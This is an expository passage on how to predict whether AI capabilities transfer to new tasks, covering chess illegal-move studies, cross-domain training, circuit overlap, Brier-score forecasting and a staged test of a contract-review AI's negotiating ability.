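Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, ran a graded test of this kind. They gave models 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached after each side made ten random moves, and 500 positions with pieces scattered at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason as little as possible, proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of the random-move positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones.

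The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has fully learned them should rarely break them. Illegal moves are therefore better evidence than weak moves, since a good move may be harder to find on a strange board. But the scattered positions are not only less familiar. They also differ in which pieces are on the board and how they are arranged, and checking whether a move is legal may take more work. Pleiss and colleagues suggest a fairer follow-up using rare positions that could arise in a real game and that match the common ones in pieces and number of legal moves. Their study also had no human baseline.

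The results also depend partly on the settings and scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 had an illegal-move rate of 72% in the scattered positions, but the researchers counted moves in invalid notation as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of its answers across the whole test. When GPT-5 could reason for longer, the average loss from its moves in scattered positions fell by 65%.

### Leaving out a whole field

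Researchers can test whether learning one thing improves another by training a model in one field and testing it in others left out of training. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on simulated household tasks such as finding and moving objects. Its success rate rose by 47.2 percentage points on those tasks but fell from 34.4% to 15.2% in a simulated online shop.

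The apparent similarity between tasks was a poor guide to how training on one would affect another. In another version of the experiment, the researchers first prepared the model with examples from several fields. Training on household tasks then reduced its success at laboratory tasks from 18% to 10%, while training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, reduced it only to 13%. Most people would have expected household training to cause the smaller drop, because household and laboratory tasks both involve handling objects in rooms.

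*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the opposite kind of result. Using only command-line tasks, researchers trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. Its predictions also improved for software engineering (by 11.5 points), web search (11.8) and the use of other software tools (5.0). Predicting what an environment will do may transfer more easily than choosing what to do in it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

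Results like these can mislead because researchers usually leave a field out of only one stage of training. If the model learned about web search in pre-training, the later training may only have helped it use that knowledge. A newer model's training data may also include the material being tested, as probably happened with the method that Epoch AI withheld in InnovationEval. Liu and colleagues used only one small model from 2024 and four environments, too few to settle which kinds of training transfer best.

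### Looking inside the model

If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two tasks, its success at one is a reason to expect success at the other. Researchers look for such mechanisms by identifying a task's circuit, the parts of the model that contribute most to its answers on that task.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models sums in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and the same sums in words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits but only 36.4% in English words. The more a model's circuit for English words overlapped with its circuit for digits, the better it did in words, with a correlation of 0.75. The result was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian.

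The method was better at predicting failure than success. A model almost always got a sum in words wrong when it barely used its digit circuit, and using the circuit made a right answer more likely, though the model still often failed. All the models were small enough to study closely, and outsiders can't examine the internal workings of most leading models.

Overlap can also mislead in both directions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from large components of five models and found that even circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their components. With one method of finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. The shared components may be ones the model needs for nearly every task.

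By contrast, *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied repeating sequences, such as weekdays, months and musical notes, and found that the circuits for these tasks had few neurons in common. Researchers could still use one task's circuit to help repair performance on another. Even different versions of a single task can have different circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one version of a task worked on another version in fewer than half of 136 pairs. A shared circuit is therefore a good reason to predict transfer, but the prediction still needs a test on the second task.

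### Scoring the predictions

A good scoring rule should penalise a forecaster more for being confidently wrong than for being unsure. One such rule is the Brier score. For each task, subtract the outcome *o* (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast probability *p* and square the result. The score is the average over all *n* tasks:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose an AI succeeds at the first two of four tasks and fails at the other two:

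| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the AI can do whatever a human expert can | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Has no idea | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Considers what each task demands | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.065 |

The first forecaster scores worse than the one who has no idea, because each failure adds 0.81 to the total before averaging and each success adds only 0.01.

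Forecasts can put tasks in the right order and still score poorly. Forecasts of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 rank both successes above both failures, but their Brier score is 0.47. They would help someone decide which task to give the AI first, but not whether to trust it with the last one.

A forecaster should also beat a simple baseline. If an AI succeeds at 90% of tasks, someone who always predicts a 90% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about individual tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts whether AI agents will complete coding tasks, uses baselines like this. For a new task, the baseline is the agent's average success rate on earlier tasks. For a new agent, it is the average success rate of other agents on the same task.

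Such baselines can be hard to beat. *Messier* (2026) used written descriptions to predict the difficulty of 9,299 tasks for AI agents. On the study's measure, where higher is better, the predictions scored between 0.484 and 0.508. Guessing the average difficulty of each task's benchmark scored 0.465, so most of the predictions' success came from knowing which benchmark a task belonged to. That knowledge wouldn't help with a task from a new source. The descriptions were more useful for comparing tasks within a benchmark, where they scored 0.263 and the baseline −0.081. Rating what each task demands, as ADeLe does, is a more promising approach for new benchmarks.

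Predicting how hard a task will be for models in general is also easier than predicting which model will fail at it. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted models' scores on school mathematics problems in a language left out of the analysis. Its predictions were off by about 3 points for the average score in a language and about 6 for individual models. Some errors were much larger, such as for Apertus-70B, which scored 23% in English although its size and the features of the language implied 75%. An accurate prediction of the average is little help to someone who plans to use only that model. *PredictaBoard* (2025) addresses this problem by scoring a model together with a method for predicting its failures.

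### From contract review to live negotiation

Suppose a company has an AI that reviews supply contracts well, and a manager claims that it can therefore negotiate them live. A testable version of the claim is that the AI finds at least 90% of the problems that senior lawyers find in written contracts, and that in 100 practice negotiations it will get terms the client accepts, within the client's limits, at least as often as the company's junior lawyers do.

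The proposed link between reviewing contracts and negotiating them is knowing which terms matter to the client and what to ask for instead. This link may look stronger than it is, because lawyers who review contracts have also bargained with other people all their lives. The AI may have read a great deal about bargaining, but its contract reviews don't show whether it can bargain.

An AI that reviews contracts well could still negotiate badly. In a review, it sees the whole contract at once, while in a negotiation it learns the facts and demands bit by bit, and the other side may bluff. It also has to keep the client's limits secret, can't easily take back a concession, and has little time to think in a spoken conversation.

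*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) provides some evidence about the first difference. It compares how models perform when they receive the same instructions all at once and when the instructions are spread over several messages. Average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the instructions were spread out, and it dropped even with only two messages. The models date from 2025 or earlier and none was negotiating, so the company shouldn't assume that its own AI would lose 25 points, but it should test this difference first.

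The company could then add the other differences in stages, using similar contracts throughout. The AI would first review contracts that arrive in pieces, then exchange written offers with a cooperative opponent, then with one who bluffs, and finally negotiate by voice with a time limit. Before the tests, a cautious forecaster might put the chance of success at 85%, 75%, 55% and 45% for the four stages, and the manager might say 90% for each. If the AI then succeeds in half of the spoken negotiations, the manager's Brier score for that stage is 0.41 and the cautious forecaster's is 0.25.

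If the AI succeeds clearly less often than the junior lawyers, that would count against the claim. With 100 negotiations each and success rates around 70%, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be due to chance, so the company might need more negotiations. It could also test the link between reviewing and negotiating directly by giving a senior lawyer's notes on each contract to a weaker AI that reviews badly. If the notes hardly improve that AI's negotiating results, its poor grasp of which terms matter isn't what limits it, and skill at reviewing is weak evidence of skill at negotiating.

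The final test should use contracts and opponents that are new to the people who wrote the AI's instructions. At least some of the opponents should be human, since an AI might do well against a copy of itself only because both bargain the same way. If the AI does as well as the junior lawyers until its opponents start to bluff, the company could let it draft offers and check the replies while a lawyer talks to the other side.
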